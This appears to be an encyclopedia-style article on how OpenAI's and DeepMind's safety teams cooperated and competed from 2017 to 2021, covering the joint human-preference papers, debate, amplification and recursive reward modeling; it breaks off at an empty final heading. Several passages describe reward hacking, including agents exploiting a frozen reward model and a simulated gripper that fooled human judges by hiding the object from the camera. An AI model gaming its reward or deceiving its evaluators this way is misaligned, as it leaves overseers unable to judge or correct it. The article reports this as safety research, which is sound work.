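# Relations between OpenAI's alignment team and DeepMind's safety team, 2017–2021

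## The two labs and their safety teams

OpenAI and DeepMind are companies that develop artificial intelligence. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Both set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Each employed a group of researchers to work out how to make such systems safe. Between 2017 and 2021 these two groups wrote papers together, developed closely related plans for supervising very capable AI, and hired from each other. Meanwhile, their employers competed for staff and for the lead in the field.

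### Basic concepts

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores how it did. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. In the standard set-up, a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes one such rule, which took two hours to write, for getting a simulated robot to do a backflip. The rule multiplies the speed of the robot's backward roll by a factor based on its height, the effort of its joints and its backward drift.

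A hand-written reward goes wrong when it measures something close to the goal instead of the goal itself. Jan Leike, then a researcher at DeepMind, retold a well-known OpenAI example in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. Researchers wanted an agent to race a boat around a track, and they rewarded it with the game's points, which came from hitting buoys along the way. The agent found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. Getting a high score without the intended result is called reward hacking. Leike compared the boat's behavior with Move 37, a move no human would have made, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Both surprised people, but AlphaGo's goal was to win the game, and it did, while the boat's points were only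 a stand-in for finishing the race.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Leike defined it for agents as acting in accordance with the user's intentions. Geoffrey Irving (2019), then a safety researcher at OpenAI, set a harder standard in his slides for the talk *Safety at OpenAI*. He wrote that systems should reliably do what humans want and would still want if they understood all the consequences. He also raised the questions of which humans this refers to and how anyone can train a system on consequences that nobody can yet see.

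Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. It matters because a system that learns from human ratings also learns the errors in those ratings. Irving illustrated the problem with a graph of reward against AI strength. Beyond human level, the reward a person predicts may diverge from the actual reward, and the agent will have learned to please a judge who can no longer understand what it does. He proposed having AI systems help with the supervision.

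### Who worked where

Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, announced the first results of the collaboration between the labs in *Learning through human feedback* (2017). They listed themselves as the DeepMind participants and Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown as the OpenAI participants. These six worked on one project, and neither group of three was a full team. Alex Ray, for instance, co-wrote OpenAI's own announcement with Amodei and Christiano.

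Leike had previously worked on pure theory. His doctorate under Marcus Hutter dealt with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal RL agent that can't be built because it would have to run every possible computer program in parallel. DeepMind's successes with deep reinforcement learning, including AlphaGo, persuaded him that the technology was promising, but there was little theory to explain it, so he turned to experiments on existing agents.

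OpenAI called its group a safety team in 2017, and Irving still spoke of "safety subteams" in 2019. By then, DeepMind had a team with "alignment" in its name.

Irving's talk, dated 24 April 2019, gives a partial picture of OpenAI's structure. He divided the lab into capability, safety and policy, and safety into four subteams:

- Reflection, the subject of most of his talk, worked on learning what humans want by asking them questions, with the aim of getting answers they would endorse after thinking it over.
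- Clarity tried to interpret the "thoughts" of neural networks, for the time being only by looking at them. Later the team hoped to train bad ones away or remove them.
- Robustness assumed that the training objective was right and asked what could still fail: disasters during training, bad behaviour on unusual inputs, or a system that cannot tell whether it has met the objective.
- Foresight studied how neural networks change as they grow, partly to help predict whether and when AGI might arrive.

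DeepMind had divided the work differently by December 2019, when the Future of Life Institute published its interview with Leike. He said he worked on a technical AGI safety team with roughly three parts. One group modelled in theory what incentives an agent would have in different situations. A second, agent analysis, tried to find out how DeepMind's strongest agents made decisions by studying their behaviour and the inside of their networks. Leike led the third, agent alignment, which worked on learning rewards from people and on extending that method to harder tasks. DeepMind also had an ethics research team and a policy team, and people elsewhere in the company studied fairness, adversarial inputs and the verification of neural networks. Leike called these efforts a portfolio, since nobody knew which approach would succeed.

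OpenAI's Reflection group and DeepMind's agent alignment group are the closest match between the two charts. Both wanted to replace the hand-written reward with human judgment and needed a way to keep that judgment useful when tasks became too hard for people. Clarity and agent analysis also overlap. DeepMind's work on incentives and OpenAI's Foresight have no obvious counterparts in the other lab's list.

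Leike defended doing this work inside companies that were racing to build AGI by arguing that anyone working on alignment should want to be part of the project that builds it. He did not think safety was something to add at a late stage, or that theory from outside would be enough. One difficulty with this argument is that if several companies might build AGI first, people who accept it will end up working for competitors.

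### Rivalry from the start

Much of the public evidence on OpenAI's founding comes from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in August 2024 over the lab's turn from nonprofit to business. Musk had founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and the case made the founders' emails public. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI and had agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

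Altman used the first phrase in a May 2015 email, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024), in which he wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The second comes from his outline for the new lab a month later, which Field lists among the trial exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. So the wish to beat Google and the wish for safety were both present from the first weeks.

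Musk was particularly hostile to DeepMind. That November he suggested the name "Freemind" for OpenAI, as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he told his co-founders that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Hiring had already caused a rift. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, and Musk said in pre-trial testimony that Google's founders and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, did everything they could to keep him. Musk also said that Google co-founder Larry Page stopped speaking to him after Sutskever left.

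Apart from their rivalry, the heads of the two labs disagreed about what safety required. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of an article by Field, identifies Hassabis as the sender of a January 2016 email to Musk about OpenAI's enthusiasm for open-sourcing AI. Hassabis wrote that publishing everything was no panacea and was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever partly conceded the point in an email to his co-founders the same day, writing that it would make sense to become less open as the field got closer to building AI.

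The labs' rivalry did not ease when their safety teams began working together. In September 2017, three months after the labs announced their first joint paper, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". In February 2018, Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member, pleaded with Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down. Musk resigned from the board four days later. According to PC Gamer, by December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at 0% without a dramatic change in its execution and resources.

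These emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared but weak evidence about DeepMind itself. The founders wrote them while raising money, recruiting or quarrelling over control, and the safety researchers took no part in the exchanges quoted here. According to The Decoder, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about the lab "absolute rubbish". He said DeepMind had opened its doors to Musk and the others, and that they abused that openness.

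The trial in spring 2026 did not settle the matter. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors ruled only on the time limit, not on the allegations, and Musk announced an appeal, The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Both parties agree, however, that Google was the rival OpenAI's founders had in mind.

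### Stated reasons to cooperate

On 12 June 2017, Leike and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was working with OpenAI because safety research "needs to be open and collaborative", so that as many people as possible adopt the best practices. This reasoning holds even between competitors. If a careless rival could cause a disaster that harms everyone, a lab benefits when that rival adopts its safety methods. DeepMind committed itself to little, however. The statement described a project already under way and covered only technical safety research, and DeepMind did not promise to share models or hold back on capabilities. A day later, OpenAI announced that the two organisations planned to continue collaborating on long-term safety, but it did not name a next project or a date.

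The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 contains a much stronger promise. OpenAI was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

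Taken at its word, this committed OpenAI to give up the race under certain conditions. The Charter does not name DeepMind, define "value-aligned" or settle who decides whether a rival qualifies. Two of OpenAI's founders had written about a possible DeepMind dictatorship only seven months before, so it is far from clear that they would have accepted DeepMind as such a project. The promise also bound only OpenAI. Until a rival came close, the Charter still required OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy without technical leadership would not be enough.

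The trigger would also be difficult to apply in practice, because OpenAI would have to know how close a competitor was to AGI, and labs might have less information by which to judge this. In the Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This was good news for the safety teams, whose research would still be shared, but it did not help either company judge the other's progress.

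OpenAI cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles the company published in April 2026 no longer include the promise.

In 2019, six weeks after OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, Irving, a member of its safety team, gave a talk whose slides listed "trust and cooperation" between AI labs, and between governments, as a goal, along with avoiding adversarial races. He put these goals under policy, not safety, but said that success in policy gives technical safety more room to work, presumably because labs that trust each other can take more time. The slide is one researcher's account of OpenAI's aims, and it mentions no agreement with DeepMind or any other lab. In the technical part of the talk, however, Irving listed a method "from DeepMind" beside two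 that OpenAI was working on, and described the three as closely related.

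## The joint papers on learning from human preferences, 2017 and 2018

Recursive reward modeling, the DeepMind method on Irving's slide, builds on research the two labs did together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train an agent without a hand-written reward. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better one in each. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. Researchers now call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In November 2018 a partly different group from the same labs published a follow-up.

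The 2017 team wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. The team had people judge a tiny sample of the agent's behaviour and used a model of their judgment to score the rest. Having a person score everything would have been impractical, because RL agents may need thousands of hours of practice.

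### How the method works

The system consists of two neural networks. The policy chooses the agent's actions, and the reward model (the paper's "reward predictor") gives a number for each step the agent takes. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
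3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far, and the updated model supplies the reward for the first process.

To get from choices to rewards, the team needed an assumption about how people choose. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards of the two clips, each summed over all the steps in the clip. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

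This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to get scores from paired comparisons. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how likely one is to beat the other. If the clips have summed rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. Comparisons therefore can't determine the reward's zero point, and the team rescaled the reward model's output before the agent trained on it.

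The reward model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the actual choices:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. These values are swapped if the person chose clip 2, and both are one half for a tie. The team threw out pairs marked "can't tell". In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip, as the model predicted, and 1.31 if the person picks the second.

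People sometimes click the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, split evenly between the two clips. The probability then becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, which is about 71% in the example. The allowance makes a bigger difference when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. If the summed rewards differ by 10, a wrong click adds 10 to the loss without the allowance and only about 3 with it.

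The team trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their predictions. To make good use of people's time, they asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure results. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped telling the agent when a game had ended, since a sudden ending can reveal that the agent has failed. Most of the human judges were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds to judge each pair of clips. For comparison, the team trained other agents on the true reward, or on the choices of a "synthetic oracle",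 a program that always selects the clip with more true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained with ordinary RL. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The team suggested that the reward model rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which makes learning easier. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except for the Ant robot, where they were more useful. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this helped more than the original reward's bonus for staying upright.

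The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so ordinary RL struggles to start learning. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices beat the one trained on the game's score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because one or two seconds of that game are hard to judge. Leike and colleagues wrote in DeepMind's announcement that the system also "failed to work at all" in Breakout. This is harsher than the paper, which reports substantial improvement there from synthetic feedback, though never to the level of ordinary RL.

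Small gaps between human and synthetic feedback in these comparisons mean little, because the human-feedback results come from one training run per task, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. Leike said in an interview (Wiblin and Harris, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, 2018) that deep RL results can vary a great deal between runs that differ only in their random seed.

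The team then turned to behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. According to OpenAI, the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. DeepMind's announcement gives the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach, but according to the paper, the authors gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves. The evidence that non-experts can teach an agent therefore comes from the tasks that already had a reward.

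Riad Akrour and colleagues had already learned rewards from human comparisons in 2012 and 2014, but in much simpler settings and with hand-coded features of the task. They also asked people to compare whole attempts rather than short clips. The 2017 team used about a hundred times as many comparisons, but less than ten times as much human time, because its clips were so short. Its method of asking for feedback closely followed that of Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012), who had tested it only with simulated answers.

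Christiano and colleagues described their contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep RL. They used human judgments on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing, so they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further. But Leike and colleagues wrote that the number would have to come down for real-world problems.

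In Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Amodei said that some colleagues at OpenAI saw the paper as ordinary machine learning rather than safety work, and did not see what it had to do with AGI. He accepted that they might be right, since future systems could be too different for the work to carry over. His approach was to find problems that exist in both weak and powerful systems and study them where experiments are possible.

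### Reward hacking when feedback stopped

The clearest safety result came from a deliberately flawed training setup, in which the team collected all the comparisons at the start and none afterwards. In Pong, a simple tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The agent was maximising the output of a reward model that had learned only part of what makes play good.

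Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris why this happens. As the agent improves, it gets into situations unlike those people have judged. Neural networks are bad at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the reward model keeps giving confident scores that are no longer meaningful, and the agent pursues them. Wiblin asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar behaviour by itself. Leike thought this was worth trying, but the team had not done so. Instead, the team kept asking people for comparisons throughout training, so that they could rate bad behaviour lower once it appeared.

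Human feedback can correct a bad habit only if people recognise it. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only looked like a grasp to the person watching. More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, because the person's judgment was mistaken. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth visible. Tasks that people don't understand well may have no similar fix. In a 2023 interview with Wiblin, Leike gave the same reason for thinking that RLHF would not scale to much smarter systems.

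### The 2018 follow-up

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed two other weaknesses. An agent that starts by acting at random may never do anything interesting enough to compare, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. The team therefore had a person show the agent how to play first.

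The agent first learned to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. A judge then compared clips of the agent's play, and these comparisons were used to train the first reward model. The agent then practised for 50 million steps in 500 rounds, with new comparisons and updates to the reward model during training. Some runs also used automatically generated comparisons, on the assumption that any clip of the expert was better than a clip of the early agent. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, or about nine hours of work at the team's assumed rate of 750 an hour. Other schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. In most experiments the judge was a synthetic oracle, which allowed many more runs.

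The team tested agents on nine Atari games, including three in which random exploration achieves almost nothing: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations enabled them to start making progress, and across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

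In the abstract, Ibarz and colleagues report that the combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, but in the results they list only Private Eye as an exception, which would make eight. The difference probably comes from the amount of feedback. In the discussion, they tie the figure of seven to about 1,000 comparisons, close to their smallest feedback schedule, so the eighth game apparently needed more.

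"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) also reports superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, but the human standard was low. The game tester lost the recorded games of Pong by eight points on average, while the agent won by about 19. In Enduro the tester averaged 641 points and the agent reached about 1,200. These results show that an agent can outperform the person it learned from, which imitation alone could hardly achieve, but not that it would beat a strong player.

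Human judges did worse in this study than the 2017 results might suggest. They were better than the synthetic oracle only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. This was partly because they made mistakes, at a rate of 5% to 10%, but they also judged play by things the game did not score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked the agent down for dying, which does not lower the score, and it became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. Such guidance had helped with Ant and Enduro in 2017, so its value seems to depend on the task and on whether the judge's idea of good play fits the score.

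The follow-up also contained a stricter test for reward hacking. The team took the fully trained reward model from their most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than training with a reward model that was still changing, although a fixed model might seem easier to learn from. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it went much worse. The new agents found loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed. A reward model that was good enough to train one agent could therefore fail when a second agent optimised it, because the second agent could reach situations that the first never had.

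When people or the oracle kept giving feedback, the team saw only temporary episodes of this kind, mostly when the labels were noisy. They concluded that ongoing feedback is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari, where cheating is easy to see on the screen. Irving, a co-author, later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Introducing him in The Cognitive Revolution episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, host Nathan Labenz described the bad behaviour of recent AI models as, broadly, different versions of reward hacking, a problem that still has no theoretical or practical solution.

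### How the labs divided the work

The 2017 paper has six authors, three from each lab, although it lists a private email address for Tom Brown instead of an affiliation. Christiano of OpenAI is the first author, Leike of DeepMind the second and Amodei of OpenAI the last. In machine learning the first author has usually done the most work and the last is often the senior researcher, but the paper has no statement of who contributed what. In the acknowledgments the authors thank both labs "for supporting and encouraging this collaboration".

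A few remarks elsewhere hint at who did what. The contractors' instructions told them to contact "@tom on slack" if the system ran out of clips, so Brown probably helped to run the labelling. Leike writes in his Foresight Institute biography, *Jan Leike*, that he "prototyped" RLHF at DeepMind. Amodei, talking to Wiblin a few weeks after publication, called it the paper "that Paul [Christiano] and I wrote", although he later named all six authors. These two descriptions are compatible, but they don't establish who had the idea or who wrote most of the code. The software doesn't show this either. The experiments combined OpenAI's Gym toolkit with an RL algorithm from DeepMind, but both were already public, so neither lab had to share private code with the other.

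Amodei told Wiblin that the joint project was partly motivated by a wish to get the two organisations to cooperate. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he thought that people who are friends and work together can settle disagreements before they turn into conflict. He recommended that listeners apply to DeepMind's safety team as well as his own. He hoped cooperation could extend to other organisations as they joined the field, but said this would not be easy. The summary published with the interview presents the cooperation as ensuring that there is "no race to deploy technologies before they're shown to be safe", a claim Amodei did not make.

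Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the collaboration had "just started" and that follow-up work was under way. He said he wished the labs would work more closely together. The interview appeared in March 2018, but they had probably recorded it some months earlier, because Leike called the June 2017 paper recent.

DeepMind had a larger part in the second paper. Of its six authors, Borja Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, and Irving and Amodei worked at OpenAI. Only Leike, Legg and Amodei had also written the first paper. The first author was now from DeepMind, and the learning algorithm and expert recordings came from an earlier DeepMind project. The acknowledgments thank individuals and the people who labelled clips, but no longer mention the labs or their collaboration.

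The two safety teams' last known joint technical paper dates from November 2018, and a limited search found no others from then until 2022. ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan*, a list of his publications, includes papers from 2020 and 2021 on learning and comparing reward functions that he wrote with Legg and researchers from outside both labs. The search is weak evidence that the joint work had ended, since it covered mainly one person's output and the teams could have kept exchanging ideas without publishing together. The labs may have stopped working together earlier or later than November 2018.

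## Three related proposals: debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling

Learning from human comparisons works only when people can tell which of two results is better. The simulated gripper of 2017 fooled its judges even on a simple task, and few people could evaluate a transit plan or a thousand-page proof. In 2018 the two labs published three methods that use AI to help the human judge. OpenAI published debate in May and iterated amplification in October, and DeepMind published recursive reward modeling in November.

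*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate the easiest ones, such as picking up a block, and an agent can copy the demonstration. They can judge but not demonstrate others, such as the backflip in the first joint paper. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. An AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to judge that criticism either, and would then need criticism of the criticism.

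The question "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" can illustrate all three methods. DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses it to show how an expert might split a question into smaller ones. The versions below for debate and recursive reward modeling are adaptations, and all the figures are invented.

### Debate

In debate, two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn it by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go. A reward model would judge most of the debates to save human time. After training, the agent can answer questions without debating them.

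Suppose Alice says that Denmark has 230,000 pineapples and Bob says six million. Bob argues that six million Danes eat about one pineapple each per year. Alice replies that a pineapple keeps for only two weeks, so the country never holds a whole year's supply. The judge only needs to know whether pineapples rot within weeks, not how the fruit trade works.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar loses to an honest opponent, and training should make both agents honest. Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Bob needs to find only one fatal flaw in Alice's case, and an agent that changes its answer halfway through loses.

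Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing three pixels each, and the judge chose between the two digits. Its accuracy rose to 88.9%, even though the liar was credited with a win on an image if any of the nine wrong digits would have won. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

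A search program chose the players' moves in this experiment by trying thousands of continuations against the judge, so the players themselves did not learn anything. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, whereas a debater using words can make things up. The team built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. They found lying extremely difficult in informal games, but left a proper experiment for later.

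### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a person, H, who can't answer a hard question alone but can split it into easier ones. Copies of the current agent, X, answer these, and the person combines the results. The paper calls this team Amplifyᴴ(X). X then learns to give the team's answer by itself. Four processes run at the same time:

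1. The person and copies of X answer some questions together, and the program records each decision the person makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate these decisions, so that the person has to make fewer of them.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions.
4. X learns by supervised learning to predict the answers from step 3 directly.

X starts out answering at random, so at first the person can answer only the questions they could answer alone. Once X has learned those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too.

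The pineapple question works with this method unchanged. The person asks how many people live in Denmark, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long the fruit is stored. If the answers are six million, one and two weeks, the person multiplies six million by 2/52 and gets about 230,000. X learns to give this number directly, and the number can then serve as one step in answering a larger question.

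Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five toy algorithmic tasks. In one, X was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict an item's position after a given number of shuffles. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, and then where an item in that position goes after another 10. A hard-coded algorithm split the questions in place of a person. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question. Training X required 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of examples.

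This was good evidence that an agent can learn from a target that changes as the agent improves, but the team acknowledged that it was no evidence that people can usefully split up real problems.

### Recursive reward modeling

DeepMind calls the general approach of the joint papers reward modeling. In the recursive version, the user trains a series of agents, starting with A₁ on a task simple enough that the user can judge it without help. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. The helping agent might summarise a long text, check facts or examine the internals of the new agent's network.

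Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user has already used reward models to train the assistants for them.

In the pineapple example, the agent would choose its own method and submit an estimate with its reasoning. One assistant would check the population and consumption figures, and another would look for anything the agent forgot, such as fruit in warehouses. The user would rate the estimate with the help of the assistants' reports, and a reward model would learn from many such ratings.

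The proposal rests on two stated assumptions: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues admit that the second fails for questions answered with only a yes, a no or a number, because checking such an answer can be as hard as finding it. They argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

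The paper set out a research agenda and did not test the recursion. The evidence it cited was for ordinary reward modeling, including the Atari results from the second joint paper. It warned that the agenda was not a finished plan and that success was not guaranteed.

### How the methods differ

| | What learns | Training signal | What must be true of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters, which can share one network | The judge's verdict on the whole debate | Can judge debates well enough that lies are harder to defend than to refute |
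| Iterated amplification | One agent, plus a model that imitates the human's splitting and combining | Answers from the human (or the imitation) working with copies of the agent | Can split questions so that several copies do better than one |
| Recursive reward modeling | A series of agents, with reward models | The user's ratings, made with help from the previous agent | Can evaluate results more easily than produce them, and can split up the evaluation without leaving gaps |

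Amplification requires the most from the human, who has to show how to reason towards an answer. In recursive reward modeling, the user only needs to judge the result, so the agent can find methods that no expert would have thought of. Leike and colleagues expected agents that imitate expert reasoning to be easier to understand and trust, but doubted that such agents would always be economically competitive.

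In debate, the opponent looks for the weak point, so the human doesn't have to think of good subquestions. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with choosing a holiday destination. If the judge can compare any two places, the debate needs only two statements. Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification would have to split the list of places again and again. But a debater has an answer to defend, while in amplification an independent copy answers each subquestion and has nothing to gain from lying.

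### Why debate and amplification are equally powerful in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to compare forms of supervision. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

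Now replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time and never makes mistakes. If H answers a question q by itself, it can handle problems in P. If an agent proposes an answer x and H checks it, they can handle NP:

∃x H(q, x), or "there is an x that H accepts".

This corresponds to ordinary learning from human feedback. Adding an opponent gives

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "there is an x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes".

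Each further round adds another "there is" or "whatever", and a polynomial number of rounds is enough for all of PSPACE.

Counting prime numbers is an example of how a weak judge can settle a question too large to work out directly. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than the judge could ever count. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

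Amplification is as powerful as debate in theory, but it uses recursion, splitting each question into subquestions that split again. PSPACE can be defined by either games of polynomial length or recursion of polynomial depth. Both methods explore the same kind of huge tree of arguments. Amplification trains an agent to approximate the result of the whole tree, while debate relies on an opponent to find the branch that exposes a false answer.

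The equivalence assumes agents with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors, and the OpenAI team called it only an analogy. Leike and colleagues extended it to recursive reward modeling. In their version, A₂ proposes x, A₁ responds with y, and each further agent adds a level. The analogy seems to fit best when the assistant looks for the strongest objection to x, as a debater would. Leike and colleagues also suggested that the agents could be copies of one agent playing against each other.

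### What the labs took from each other

The OpenAI team wrote that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Their debate paper, published in May, cites the amplification paper, which came out five months later, so the idea of amplification was already circulating inside OpenAI. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers. Leike and Victoria Krakovna, both of DeepMind, commented on early versions of the debate paper.

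DeepMind drew more heavily on OpenAI's work. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning. They credit the complexity analogy to the debate paper. They also thank 38 people for detailed feedback, listing Christiano first and including Irving and Amodei. A month earlier, Christiano and colleagues had written that for many important applications they would probably learn a reward function from the amplified human and train the agent on it. This is close to DeepMind's proposal, though it is unclear from the published papers who thought of it first.

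The teams' thanks to each other and the concepts their papers share are good evidence that they discussed unpublished work while writing separately, though acknowledgments can't show how much anyone's comments changed a paper. In its paper, DeepMind's team called the digit experiment promising but asked whether honesty still has the advantage in debate when statements are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

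### Objections and replies

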